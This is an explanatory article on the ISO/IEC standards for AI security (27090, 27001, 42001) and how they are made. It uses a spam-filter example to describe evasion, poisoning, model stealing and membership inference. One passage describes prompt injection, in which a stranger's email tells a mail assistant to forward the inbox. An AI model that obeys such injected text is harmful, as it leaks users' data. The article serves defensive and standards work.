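# ISO/IEC standards for the security of AI systems

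## How ISO/IEC standards are made and what attacks on AI systems are

ISO/IEC 27090 is the first international standard devoted to attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as tampering with the data from which a model learns. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it on 14 October 2026, after work that began in 2022. It recommends measures against these attacks but sets no requirements, so no company can hold a certificate for it. Organizations can apply its guidance within ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, or ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, both of which do lead to certificates.

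### The committees

The members of ISO and IEC, called national bodies in the rules, are national standards organizations such as BSI in the United Kingdom, DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Computing concerns both organizations, so they run a joint technical committee for it, JTC 1, in which each country has one vote.

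Two of JTC 1's subcommittees matter for AI security. SC 42 writes standards on artificial intelligence, including ISO/IEC 42001. SC 27 writes standards on information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection, including ISO/IEC 27090. The two subcommittees send each other representatives, who may comment and attend meetings but cannot vote.

SC 27 is large. It started in 1990 with 18 participating members. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), a profile of the committee from August 2026, counts 55 participating and 39 observing members and over 2,000 registered experts, with 257 publications to date and 69 standards under development. DIN runs the secretariat. The drafting happens in five working groups, four of which come up again in the history of AI security:

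- WG 1 handles information security management systems and looks after ISO/IEC 27001.
- WG 3 handles security evaluation and testing, including ISO/IEC 15408, the "Common Criteria" for judging the security of IT products.
- WG 4 handles security controls and services. ISO/IEC 27090 is its project.
- WG 5 handles identity management and privacy, including ISO/IEC 27091, the privacy companion to ISO/IEC 27090.

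(WG 2 deals with cryptography.)

A participating member, or P-member, must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. A P-member that fails to vote gets a reminder, and it becomes an observer if it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks. An observing member, or O-member, receives the documents and may comment. Outside bodies such as industry associations and professional societies can join as liaison organizations. They do not vote, but under the rules their comments get the same treatment as a country's. Liaisons in the highest category, A, may also propose new standards and place experts in working groups. Those experts, like the ones countries appoint, act in a personal capacity.

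### From idea to published standard

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in the 2026 edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, the common rulebook of both organizations. A new standard passes through these stages:

| Stage | Document | Who acts | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item (PWI) | The committee explores a subject | A proposal within 24 months |
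| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members vote for 12 weeks, or 8 | Two thirds of the P-members voting; in a committee of SC 27's size, five of those in favour must also name experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | Experts in a working group write | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Committee draft (CD) | P-members, O-members and liaisons comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus of the P-members |
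| Enquiry | Draft international standard (DIS) | All national bodies may vote, for 12 weeks | Two thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft international standard (FDIS) | All national bodies may vote, for 6 weeks | The same two conditions |
| Publication | International standard | The central offices in Geneva | Publication within six weeks |

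Consensus here means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and the committee chair decides whether it exists. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve such opposition but need not succeed. A chair who doubts whether a revised draft has consensus can rely on a two-thirds vote.

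SC 27, with 55 P-members and 39 observers, shows how the double threshold works at the enquiry and approval stages. If all the P-members vote and nobody else does, 14 votes against are enough to stop a draft, because 14 is just over a quarter of 55. If all the observers also vote, and vote in favour, it takes 19 P-members voting against to stop the draft under the two-thirds rule. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments do not count, so a country that wants to block a draft has to explain what is wrong with it.

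If a DIS vote succeeds and the committee makes no technical changes in response to the comments, the text goes straight to publication. If the committee does make technical changes, it normally issues an FDIS, after which the technical content can no longer change. The offices in Geneva keep any further comments for the next review, so an attack that becomes known during the final vote cannot enter the text.

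ISO sells most of its standards. A committee has to ask for a document to be free, as SC 27 did in October 2024 for one of its technical reports. ISO also sells ISO/IEC 27090, and much of what the public knows about it comes from ISO's summaries and from people who bought it.

### Deadlines and reviews

The deadlines changed just as ISO/IEC 27090 came out. Under the older rules, which ISO/IEC (2024) published as a supplement for JTC 1, every new project had 18, 24 or 36 months to reach publication. The committee had to have its DIS ready 12 months before that deadline and could get one extension of up to nine months. A project that missed its limit without a committee decision lapsed automatically.

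ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 40th SC27 Plenary Oct2024* (2024) show that the committee put a short technical report on quantum key distribution on the 18-month track and gave a revision of ISO/IEC 27004, on measuring information security, 36 months. The revision's schedule planned a first working draft in December 2024, a committee draft a year later, a DIS a year after that and publication in December 2027. The committee also gave six projects nine more months. For one, the stated reason was that consensus had taken longer than expected.

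In a circular of 1 May 2026, ISO (2026) announced the end of the tracks, with new rules to take effect on 5 October, nine days before ISO/IEC 27090 appeared. Every project now has 36 months to reach the approval stage, and an international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. The circular presents this as a stricter timeline, which it is compared with an open-ended process, but a committee that would once have chosen 18 or 24 months no longer has to commit to those limits under the general rule. The circular mentions no change to the voting thresholds, only a clarification of which votes to leave out of the count.

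Under both sets of rules, the preliminary stage doesn't count toward the project's time limit. A PWI could last three years under the old ISO rule and can last two under the new one. A subject can therefore spend up to six years in committee before the final vote (24 months, then 36, then 12) without missing a deadline, not counting the vote on the proposal. A standard that took more than four years from the first preliminary work is well within that limit.

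Until now SC 27 has held a periodic "systematic review" of its published texts, in which members say whether a text should stay as it is. In resolutions from October 2024, SC 27 confirmed international standards for five more years and technical specifications for three. From May 2027 a "stability date" replaces the systematic review. The committee names a year up to which it expects the text to remain unchanged, and it must review the text before that year ends. A first edition gets at most five years, and each later confirmation can add up to 12 years.

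These are upper limits, since a committee may begin a revision whenever it thinks one necessary. But a revision has to go through drafting and voting again, and there is no quicker way to add new technical content. The ISO/IEC rules allow corrections only for errors and ambiguities, and expressly not for information that has become outdated since publication.

### Guidance, requirements and certificates

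SC 27 publishes three main kinds of document. An international standard goes through the full procedure. A technical specification (TS) suits a subject that is still under development. It can contain requirements, but it skips the enquiry stage and needs only one eight-week ballot, with two thirds of the P-members voting in favour. Committees also use a TS as a fallback when they cannot settle all the technical issues of a standard in time. A technical report (TR) is for information only, such as a survey of the state of the art, and a simple majority of the P-members voting can approve it. A TR cannot contain requirements or recommendations, so a committee that wants to tell readers what they should do about an attack has to publish a standard or a TS.

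The wording of a document, rather than its type, determines whether anyone can be audited against it. A requirements standard uses "shall", so anyone who claims to conform must do what it says, and an auditor can check. A guidance standard uses "should", so readers can decide not to follow it without violating anything. The two often come in pairs. ISO/IEC 27001 contains the requirements for an information security management system, which is how an organization sets policy, assesses its risks, acts on them and reviews the result. ISO/IEC 27003 gives guidance on how to meet those requirements. ISO/IEC 27090 is a full international standard, with all the votes that entails, but it contains only guidance.

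A company that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate hires a certification body, usually a private firm, because ISO and IEC do not issue certificates. The certification body's auditors examine the company's management system. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. The rules for the auditors are also standards. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Overview of SC 27 Structure, Members and Work Programme* (2022), WG 1 writes the requirements for accreditation, certification and the management system.

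A certificate of this kind covers how an organization manages risk and does not show that a particular product withstands attack. For a Common Criteria certificate, which covers a product, a laboratory evaluates the product against stated security requirements and a certification body confirms the result.

### Attacks on a trained model

Most of the older work in SC 27 assumes an attacker who breaks into a system by stealing a password or exploiting a programming error. A trained model, such as a spam filter, can fail without any break-in.

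Suppose a mail provider trains a spam filter on messages that its users have sorted into wanted and unwanted. Training gives each word a weight, positive if the word occurs mostly in spam and negative if it occurs mostly in wanted mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a new message and moves the message to the junk folder if the total is above 3. In this example, "prize" has a weight of 3, "transfer" 2, "meeting" −2 and "minutes" −1 (the numbers are invented).

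Evasion means crafting an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. For example, a spam filter scores a message about a prize and a bank transfer at 5 and sends it to junk. If the spammer adds a line about the minutes of a meeting, the score falls to 2 and the filter delivers the message. The filter still runs as its makers wrote it, and nobody has tampered with the provider's computers.

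The spammer can also tamper with the filter's training. If the provider retrains the filter every week on whatever users mark as wanted, the spammer can open a few thousand accounts, send them messages about prizes and mark every one as wanted until the weight of "prize" drops to 0. The original message then scores 2 and gets through without any disguise. This is an example of poisoning, which is tampering with training data or with a model so that the model learns or contains wrong behaviour.

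Other attacks target the information a model holds. Model stealing means copying a model by taking its files or by training another model on its answers. For example, someone who sends the spam filter enough test messages and notes which ones end up in junk can train a second filter that behaves much like the first, then test spam on the copy in private.

The filter's answers can also reveal its training data. If the filter reports its scores, and the name of an obscure project scores far below zero, the training set probably included wanted mail about that project. Membership inference uses a model's outputs to learn whether a particular record was in its training data, and model inversion uses them to reconstruct training data.

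The last attack, prompt injection, uses text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. If the provider replaces the filter with an assistant that reads incoming mail and acts on it, a stranger could send a message telling the assistant to forward them the whole inbox. The model receives both the user's instructions and the stranger's message as text, so it may obey the stranger.

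Some of these attacks can also start with an ordinary break-in. An intruder on the provider's server can copy the model's files or alter the training data directly. Access rights, logging and other familiar information security controls help against such an intruder, but not against the spammer with the meeting minutes, who only sent an email.

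## 2018 to 2022: the first reports on trustworthy AI and the proposal for a security standard

SC 42, the younger of the two subcommittees, had already described most attacks like the spammer's before SC 27 started on a standard for them. According to ISO/IEC's *SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), JTC 1 created SC 42 as a "system integration entity" for AI, its members first met in Beijing in April 2018, and the management boards of ISO and IEC confirmed it the following month. In Beijing, the members also resolved to include societal concerns about AI in their programme. SC 42 therefore considered security as part of the broader question of whether people can trust AI systems.

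### The trustworthiness report of 2020

An early result was ISO/IEC TR 24028, a technical report titled *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020). India later adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the report, trustworthiness means the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", and security is one of its characteristics, along with reliability, privacy, safety and others. About one and a half of the report's 43 pages cover security threats specific to AI.

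SC 42 named three such threats, on top of ordinary ones such as software bugs and data breaches:

- Data poisoning. A model that keeps learning from new data online is especially exposed, as the spam filter is when it retrains on its users' markings. SC 42 suggested filtering the training data for anomalies.
- Adversarial attacks, which is SC 42's term for evasion. Its example is a slightly altered traffic sign that a self-driving car misreads.
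- Model stealing by means of large numbers of queries.

Adversarial attacks get the most space. SC 42 pointed to research by Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues, which had shown that small changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a neural network misclassify it. A neural network is a model made of many simple connected units, and training sets the weights of the connections. Attackers and defenders had been in an "arms race" ever since. Somebody often found a stronger attack that made a newly published defence useless within a few weeks, which is less time than a ballot on a draft international standard takes.

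SC 42 also played down the danger of adversarial attacks a little, writing that they are hard to generalize and depend on close knowledge of a network's internal structure, which operators usually hide. The report's next paragraph, on model stealing, weakens that reassurance, because an attacker with a stolen copy can study the copy's internal structure instead.

The report's definition of security fits only some of these attacks. SC 42 took it from a software quality standard, in which a secure system gives people and other systems only the access to data that they are authorized to have. Under this definition, a thief who copies the model's files breaches security, but the spammer who adds a line about the minutes of a meeting does not, because anyone may send an email and the spammer gets no data in return. The definition therefore excludes evasion, although SC 42 listed it as a security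 threat.

The report has no heading for membership inference or model inversion, although SC 42 noted that the queries an attacker uses to steal a model can also expose sensitive information about individuals. The chapter on mitigation deals mostly with transparency, explainability, human control, bias, hardware faults and testing, and has no heading for poisoning or model stealing. SC 42 concluded that nobody had yet established quantifiable measures of quality, or repeatable processes, for building trust in AI systems.

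### Measuring the robustness of neural networks

SC 42 turned to measurement in *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, 2021), also a technical report. It defined robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". These include attacks, but also hardware failures and non-malicious changes in the data, such as a change in how people write emails.

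The report lays out a workflow of six steps. An organization states what kind of robustness it wants and how it will measure it, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the outcome, interprets it and decides whether the system has met the goal. If the system has not, the organization goes back to whichever step needs changing. The tests can use three kinds of method, which a mail provider could apply to its spam filter as follows:

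- Statistical methods measure performance on a chosen set of data and then again under changed conditions. The provider could add random lines of everyday text to 10,000 known spam messages and count how many the filter still catches.
- Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in some range. Suppose that no word in the filter has a weight below −2. Each added word can then lower a message's total by at most 2, so a message that scores 8 stays above the threshold of 3 whichever two words a spammer adds. A third word could bring it down to 2 and get it delivered.
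- Empirical methods rely on field trials, observation and expert judgement. The provider could let a few hundred customers use the filter for a month and ask them what they think of it. Another tester might not get the same answer, so SC 42 advised combining these methods with statistical ones.

Statistical tests can make a system look safer than it is. If only one in a hundred random additions gets a message past the filter, the average result is good, but a spammer can look for that one addition and use it every time. A formal proof covers the worst case, but only within the range it assumes (two added words, say), and a neural network is much harder to reason about than a sum of word weights. SC 42 acknowledged that tests are unlikely to cover enough of the possible inputs to guarantee anything, and that proofs usually need approximations because a network has so many inputs and parameters.

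SC 42 was blunter about adversarial examples than it had been the year before. It wrote that deep neural networks, those with many layers, have "built-in malfunctions" that are not simple to fix, and that the known remedies work only to a degree. If testers find an input that fools the system, the system can at least raise an alarm when the same pattern recurs.

A robustness test is useful for defending an AI system against evasion but much less useful against other attacks. A model can maintain its full performance while someone copies it or extracts personal data from it. A poisoned model can also pass the test if the poisoning only affects inputs that the testers did not think of.

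### A shared vocabulary

SC 42's two reports defined even "neural network" differently. The 2020 report took its definition from a vocabulary for surface chemical analysis, and the 2021 report took one from a general dictionary of information technology. ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, gave the committees a common source of definitions. It came out in July 2022 as a full international standard, and its stated uses include the development of other standards.

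One of its basic terms is "AI system". A report by ITU (2025), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, quotes the definition: an engineered system that generates outputs, such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that humans have set. Because this definition includes more than the trained model, a security standard that adopts it can cover the mail provider's whole filtering system, including how it collects users' markings, not just the word weights.

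SC 42 has since begun to amend the vocabulary, because the 2022 edition came out just before generative AI became widely used. A draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), adds definitions of generative AI and "AI model". Voting on it closed on 18 November 2025. A second amendment has been in progress since October 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* in the project list of DIN, the German standards body.

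In mid-2026 the current editions of the two technical reports were still the 2020 text on trustworthiness and the 2021 text on robustness, so neither covers prompt injection. SC 42 has added to the robustness report without replacing it. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is an international standard on how to choose and apply formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, has taken longer. Filip (2024), who leads the SC 42 working group on trustworthiness responsible for the series, told SC 42 in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* that the experts working on part 3 had cancelled two meetings for lack of contributions. By June 2026 the national bodies had finished voting on the draft international standard of part 3.

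### Preliminary work item 7699

Meanwhile, other standards bodies were writing about AI security as a subject of its own. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, finished its 24-page report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020) in December 2020. Singapore's Information Technology Standards Committee followed with *Artificial intelligence (AI) security* (2021), guidance for managers on the design stage of AI systems. ISO and IEC had only SC 42's page and a half on the subject and its report on robustness.

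The project that closed this gap began in SC 27's working group 4 as "Guidance for addressing security threats and failures in artificial intelligence". ISO/IEC's *Overview of SC 27* (2022) lists it as preliminary work item 7699, in its second round as of 19 May 2022. Preliminary status did not commit SC 27 to a standard. Two other items in the working group were already in their fifth round, and for another, on security operations centres, the group first wanted to find out whether a standard was viable.

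According to the entry for item 7699, attackers can make AI systems fail because of how people develop them and how heavily they depend on data. The working group therefore proposed to describe these failures, explain which threats and vulnerabilities cause them, and use this to determine which measures are necessary. It intended the guidance for organizations that use AI as well as those that develop it.

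In the spam filter example, the middle step is needed because both of the spammer's attacks end with the filter delivering the same message, so a provider that looks only at the failure cannot tell them apart. In the evasion attack, the threat is a sender who adds harmless words, and the vulnerability is that these words can cancel out suspicious ones. The provider could test the filter on disguised spam and limit how far harmless words can lower a score. In the poisoning attack, the threat is someone who controls thousands of accounts, and the vulnerability is that the provider trains on their markings without checking them. Testing with disguised spam would not help against this attack, and the provider would have to verify accounts or give new ones less influence.

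This approach went further than SC 42's list of threats because it connected each threat to its effects and to something an organization could do. But a committee can trace only the failures it already knows about, so the text leaves out attacks that nobody has yet described. The approach still lasted, and the scope of the later committee draft of ISO/IEC 27090 is close to the wording of item 7699.

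### Why the work went to the security committee

SC 42 could have claimed the project, since ISO describes it as the focus of JTC 1's programme on AI and it had published on these attacks two years earlier. SC 27's 2022 scope did not mention AI, and neither did the list of digital environments in the scope of its working group 4, which named cloud computing, "cyber", the internet and organizations.

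The committees' scopes are still the best evidence for why SC 27 got the work. SC 42's role includes guiding other committees that deal with applications of AI, so it does not have to write every standard on the subject itself. SC 27 writes generic methods and guidelines for security, and its working group 4 is responsible for security controls throughout the life of a system. In 2022 the group already had security projects on big data, the internet of things and industrial internet platforms, so AI was a natural addition. SC 42 had also relied on SC 27's work in 2020, when it took its definition of a vulnerability from ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for information security management.

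There was probably a practical reason too. Many of the organizations that would need the guidance already managed their security under ISO/IEC 27001, and protecting an AI system is partly ordinary information security. A standard from SC 42 would have had to repeat much of SC 27's guidance or refer readers to it.

SC 42 listed SC 27 as a liaison committee by December 2020, and in April 2023 it re-established a group to support what it called an "enhanced liaison" with SC 27. The division of work was clear by October 2024. According to Filip, the trustworthiness group followed SC 27's projects on security and privacy, while its own recent projects covered functional safety, explainability, controllability, human oversight, bias, transparency and quality evaluation.

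Robustness stayed with SC 42, so both committees cover evasion. SC 42 writes about how to measure whether small changes to an input can fool a model, and SC 27 writes about what an organization should do when an attacker makes such changes on purpose. A mail provider that wants to address evasion thoroughly needs documents from both. Filip also noted that SC 42 still had nothing on the robustness of AI other than neural networks. That left out the filter in the example, which only adds up word weights.

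### Security and privacy across AI use cases

While the security standard was still a draft, SC 27 published another document on AI, the technical report *Security and privacy in artificial intelligence use cases* (ISO/IEC TR 27563, 2023). SC 42 had catalogued examples of how organizations use AI in ISO/IEC TR 24030, and the report sets out best practices for assessing the security and privacy of those examples.

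An assessment starts with the AI system as a whole, then covers concerns, risks, controls, assurance (the grounds for believing the controls work) and plans. SC 27 treated security and privacy separately because their analyses can differ. For the spam filter, thousands of fake accounts are a security concern. A score that reveals a confidential project's name is a security concern for the company running the project, and it becomes a privacy concern if the name is a person's.

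The report could not replace the standard that working group 4 had in mind. SC 27 called its contents best practices but could not formally recommend them in a technical report. The document is also organized by use case rather than by attack. This helps a company whose system resembles one in the catalogue, but others have to work out how far the examples apply. A security team that has just learned of a new way to poison training data needs to know which of its systems are vulnerable and what to do about each, which it cannot learn from an assessment of somebody else's use case.

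## 2022 to 2025: what ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 require about AI security

While SC 27 was working on its guidance about attacks, organizations could already get certified to two broader standards: ISO/IEC 27001, which SC 27 revised in 2022, and ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023. Both require an organization to look for risks and deal with them. Attacks on its trained models are among those risks, although neither standard is specifically about such attacks.

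### How ISO/IEC 27001 works

ISO/IEC 27001 sets no minimum level of security. It requires a procedure, which is the same for a bank and a two-person start-up. ISO/IEC (2022) set out the steps in the final draft of the current edition:

1. Scope (clause 4.3). The organization decides what its management system covers and writes it down. It has to consider where its work depends on other organizations, so a mail provider that rents its spam filter can't overlook the company that runs it.
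2. Risk assessment (clause 6.1.2). The organization sets criteria, including which risks it is prepared to accept. It identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information within the scope and names an owner for each. It then estimates how serious the consequences would be and how likely they are, and ranks the risks.
3. Risk treatment (clause 6.1.3). The organization decides what to do about each risk and which controls it needs. It compares its choice with the list of controls in Annex A, to make sure it has not forgotten any, and draws up a plan. The risk owners must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.
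4. Audit and improvement (clauses 9 and 10). The organization measures how well its system works and audits itself, and top management reviews the results. If the organization finds that it is breaking a requirement, it has to fix the problem and deal with the cause.

Risk treatment also produces the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the organization needs, why it needs them, and whether each control is in place yet. It also gives a reason for each Annex A control the organization has left out.

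According to the abstract of the published edition, an organization that skips any requirement in clauses 4 to 10 cannot claim conformity. However, it can leave out any control in Annex A if it can justify doing so, and it can design its own controls or take them from any source. It can therefore add measures against attacks on AI, and since October 2026 these can include the ones in ISO/IEC 27090.

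Whether an organization has to add AI-specific controls depends on what its risk assessment finds. Under ISO/IEC 27001, that assessment covers risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see the information, integrity means that it is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorized people can use it when they need it. Most attacks on AI threaten at least one of these. Poisoning damages the integrity of training data. Model stealing and membership inference breach confidentiality, as does an assistant that forwards a user's emails to an unauthorized person.

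Evasion is harder to classify, as it was under SC 42's 2020 definition of security, because the spammer with the meeting minutes needs no access to the provider's data and doesn't interrupt the service. A careful provider will treat a wrong result from the filter as a loss of integrity, but an auditor would struggle to fault a provider that didn't.

### What the 93 controls protect

Annex A describes each control briefly. ISO/IEC 27002:2022 explains the controls in more detail, and IT Governance's *ISO/IEC 27002:2022* describes it as guidelines for supporting a management system based on ISO/IEC 27001. Like ISO/IEC 27090, ISO/IEC 27002 contains only guidance. According to the guide *ISO 27001*, the 2022 revision cut the number of controls from 114 to 93 and sorted them into organizational, people, physical and technological controls.

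Several of the controls already protect AI assets. In Advisera's *How to handle artificial intelligence threats using ISO 27001*, the consultant Rhand Leal applies eleven of them to AI systems. The mail provider could use some of them as follows:

- Inventory of assets (control 5.9). The provider lists the filter's weights and training messages next to its servers and laptops, and makes somebody responsible for them.
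- Access control (5.15). Only the few employees who train the filter can change the weights or the training messages.
- Supplier relationships (5.19). If the provider buys a model from another company, it makes sure that the seller meets its security requirements.
- Secure development (8.25) and change management (8.32). Employees follow fixed rules when they build the filter, and somebody assesses each change before it goes live.

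Logging (8.15) is just as useful as Leal's eleven controls, because a record of who changed the training data helps the provider find out how somebody tampered with it.

These controls predate the widespread use of AI, and applying them to a model can raise new questions. The filter in the example retrains every week, and two readings of change management seem defensible. If the provider counts each retraining as a change, somebody has to assess it and may notice that the weight of "prize" has dropped from 3 to 0. If the provider counts only changes to the program code, the poisoned filter goes live without a check.

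None of the 93 controls mentions AI, and none names poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing or prompt injection. Leal does list several of these attacks as threats, but without matching them to the controls. Matching them shows where the gaps are:

| Attack | Ordinary controls that help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Access control and logging help keep intruders away from the training data | Users who mark spam as wanted |
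| Evasion | Security testing, if the testers try disguised spam | Disguises that the testers did not try |
| Model stealing | Access control protects the model's files | Training a copy on the model's answers |
| Membership inference and model inversion | Classification tells the provider which training data is sensitive | Answers that reveal the data |
| Prompt injection | Access control limits what an assistant can open or send | Hostile text in a message that the assistant is supposed to read |

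In nearly every row, the remaining attacker uses the system much as an ordinary customer or correspondent would. OWASP, an open community for software security, calls such attacks "threats through use" in its AI Exchange, a free guide to AI security. It distinguishes them from threats during development and threats to the ordinary software around a model. The controls in Annex A are strongest against attacks on ordinary software and weakest against threats through use.

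The controls for suppliers and secure development apply to the development of AI systems, but a security team may apply them too narrowly. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* notes that a malicious data-processing library or training framework can access the training data or the model's parameters, even if nobody installs it on the live system. A mail provider that checks only the software on its mail servers would miss it.

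### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) applies to any organization that provides or uses AI. The organization must first determine its role, for example as the developer of an AI system or as a customer, because the role affects which requirements and controls apply. The steps after that resemble those of ISO/IEC 27001, but the risks are different. The organization has to set objectives for its AI and identify the risks that help or hinder it in meeting them. It must consider the consequences for individuals and society as well as for itself.

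This makes evasion easier to include. Suppose the mail provider sets an objective of catching 99% of spam. Disguised messages threaten that objective, so the provider has to assess them, whether or not they affect the integrity of any information. But the provider chooses its own objectives, and if they cover only fairness to senders and explaining the filter's decisions, it could overlook evasion again.

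ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a Statement of Applicability. Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, it doesn't require the organization to state whether each control is already in place. But a note to the definition requires the statement to reflect all the risks the organization has identified, along with the controls for them, so a reader can check whether the organization considered poisoning. An ISO/IEC 27001 statement doesn't have to list risks, so "access control" could be there because of poisoning or because of stolen laptops.

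The AI system impact assessment (clause 6.1.4) has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 27001. The organization must assess how its AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies, given how it deploys the system, the use it intends and any "foreseeable misuse". For the spam filter, the organization might consider a customer who loses money because a fraudulent message got through, or one who misses a job offer that went to junk. A spammer's tricks are foreseeable, but they may not count as misuse of the filter, since "misuse" could mean only mistakes and abuses by the filter's own users.

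Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls in nine groups. These cover AI policies, internal organization, resources, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, the standard also contains guidance on how to implement the controls in Annex A. This guidance is in Annex B, which is about 25 pages long, roughly half the document.

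Security is one of many concerns in ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction mentions it alongside safety, fairness, transparency and data quality, and Annex C lists it as a possible organizational objective. Some controls help with security even though it isn't their main subject. For instance, the control on data provenance could lead the mail provider to record which accounts its training messages came from, which would make thousands of new accounts easier to spot. Event logs from the running system could show that somebody is sending the filter a suspicious number of test messages.

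No control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions a specific attack. The guidance in Annex B comes closer, but only slightly on development. According to OWASP AI Exchange, Annex B's section on data for developing AI systems mentions the security risks to that data only briefly.

This is partly by design. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard offers a way to manage AI across an organization and does not go into the details of specific applications. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an unsigned reference page on ai-era.pages.dev, is more critical, describing the standard as delegating all technical security to ISO/IEC 27001, which has no controls specific to AI either. The gap is real, but "delegating" is too strong, because an organization can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without ever having applied ISO/IEC 27001. Such an organization has to find its technical security controls somewhere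 else.

SC 42 published ISO/IEC 23894:2023, which gives guidance on risk assessment but sets no requirements, ten months before ISO/IEC 42001. It adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to organizations that develop, provide or use AI. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to ISO/IEC 23894 for help with deciding how much risk to accept and putting risk management into practice. The risk process in ISO/IEC 27001 also follows the principles of ISO 31000, so a company can use one method for both ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001.

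### One audit for both standards

All recent ISO and IEC management system standards share a harmonized structure, with the same clause numbers, titles and core terms, and much of the same text. Clause 5 covers leadership, clause 7 support such as staff and documents, clause 9 evaluation and clause 10 improvement. A mail provider with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate already has internal audits, a management review and a way of controlling documents, and can extend them to AI.

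ISO/IEC 42001 encourages organizations to integrate their AI management system with their other management systems. BSI (2025) told companies in a webinar that Annex D covers integrating it with ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27701 on privacy and ISO 9001 on quality. Advisera's *How to integrate ISO 42001 and ISO 27001* recommends a single management system for the clauses the two standards share, and one process for managing risk.

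Some of the work stays separate. The scopes can differ, since an organization may want its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to cover the whole company and its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to cover one product. The impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires is additional work. The organization also has to go through Annex A of each standard, with 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27001 and 38 in ISO/IEC 42001, and justify any it leaves out. Some of these 131 decisions overlap, such as those about suppliers.

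An auditor can then examine both at once. DQS, a certification body, advertises integrated assessments as a way to make audits considerably shorter. Dynascale, a technology group in Douglas that designs and operates AI for hotels, shops, banks and other businesses, went through one combined audit. According to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026), the auditors found no non-conformances, and the British Assessment Bureau awarded the company both certificates.

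ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It covers how competent their auditors must be, how to calculate the time an audit needs and what the certification documents must contain, according to ai-era.pages.dev. Before that, certification bodies had to rely on the general rules for auditing management systems, which do not require any knowledge of AI. Some of the best-known certificates date from this period, including the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced in November 2024. Customers had less reason then to assume that two certification bodies had been equally thorough, although a certificate from 2024 is not necessarily worse than one from 2026.

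### What the two certificates show about security

Holding certificates for both ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI, does not show that a company's AI systems are secure. Some companies nevertheless describe these standards as if they certified secure AI. CyCognito, a security vendor, writes that ISO/IEC 42001 and a framework from the US standards institute NIST both give guidance on securing AI systems. It sees an advantage in ISO/IEC 42001 because a business can have an independent auditor confirm its compliance.

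The auditors read the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, interview employees and check samples of records to see whether the organization does what its documents say it does. If the mail provider lists a monthly test with disguised spam among its controls, an auditor can ask for recent results and what the provider did about them. The auditor doesn't write disguised spam to see whether it gets through. If the provider has no such test, the auditor can ask why, but neither standard requires one by name.

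The organization also decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one mail provider tolerates one disguised message in a hundred getting through and another tolerates one in five. Both providers can meet every requirement of the two standards, as long as each has assessed the risk properly and the right people have accepted the remaining risk. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 27001, others can use the standard to assess whether an organization meets its "own information security requirements". ISO/IEC also warned, in a note to the definition of "control", that controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume.

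A certificate also covers only the activities in its scope. DIN's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, issued by TÜV SÜD (2025), covers the development, operation and support of digital platforms that help manage standards. It certifies that DIN applies a management system "according to 'Statement of Applicability'", so anyone who wants to know which controls that involves has to ask for the statement. IBM's certificate, from Bureau Veritas, covers far more, from software and consulting to the company's internal IT, and cites a Statement of Applicability from 27 May 2026. Neither scope mentions AI. The AWS certificate from 2024 does, but it covered only four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, so a customer of any other AWS service could not rely on it.

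A certificate also lasts much longer than a version of the filter. DIN's runs from August 2025 to August 2028. In between, auditors return for shorter surveillance audits. AWS had its first one a year after it announced its certificate, and the auditors reported no findings. In that year, the spam filter would have retrained about 52 times. An audit can establish that the provider's retraining process is sound, but not that every version was free of poisoning.

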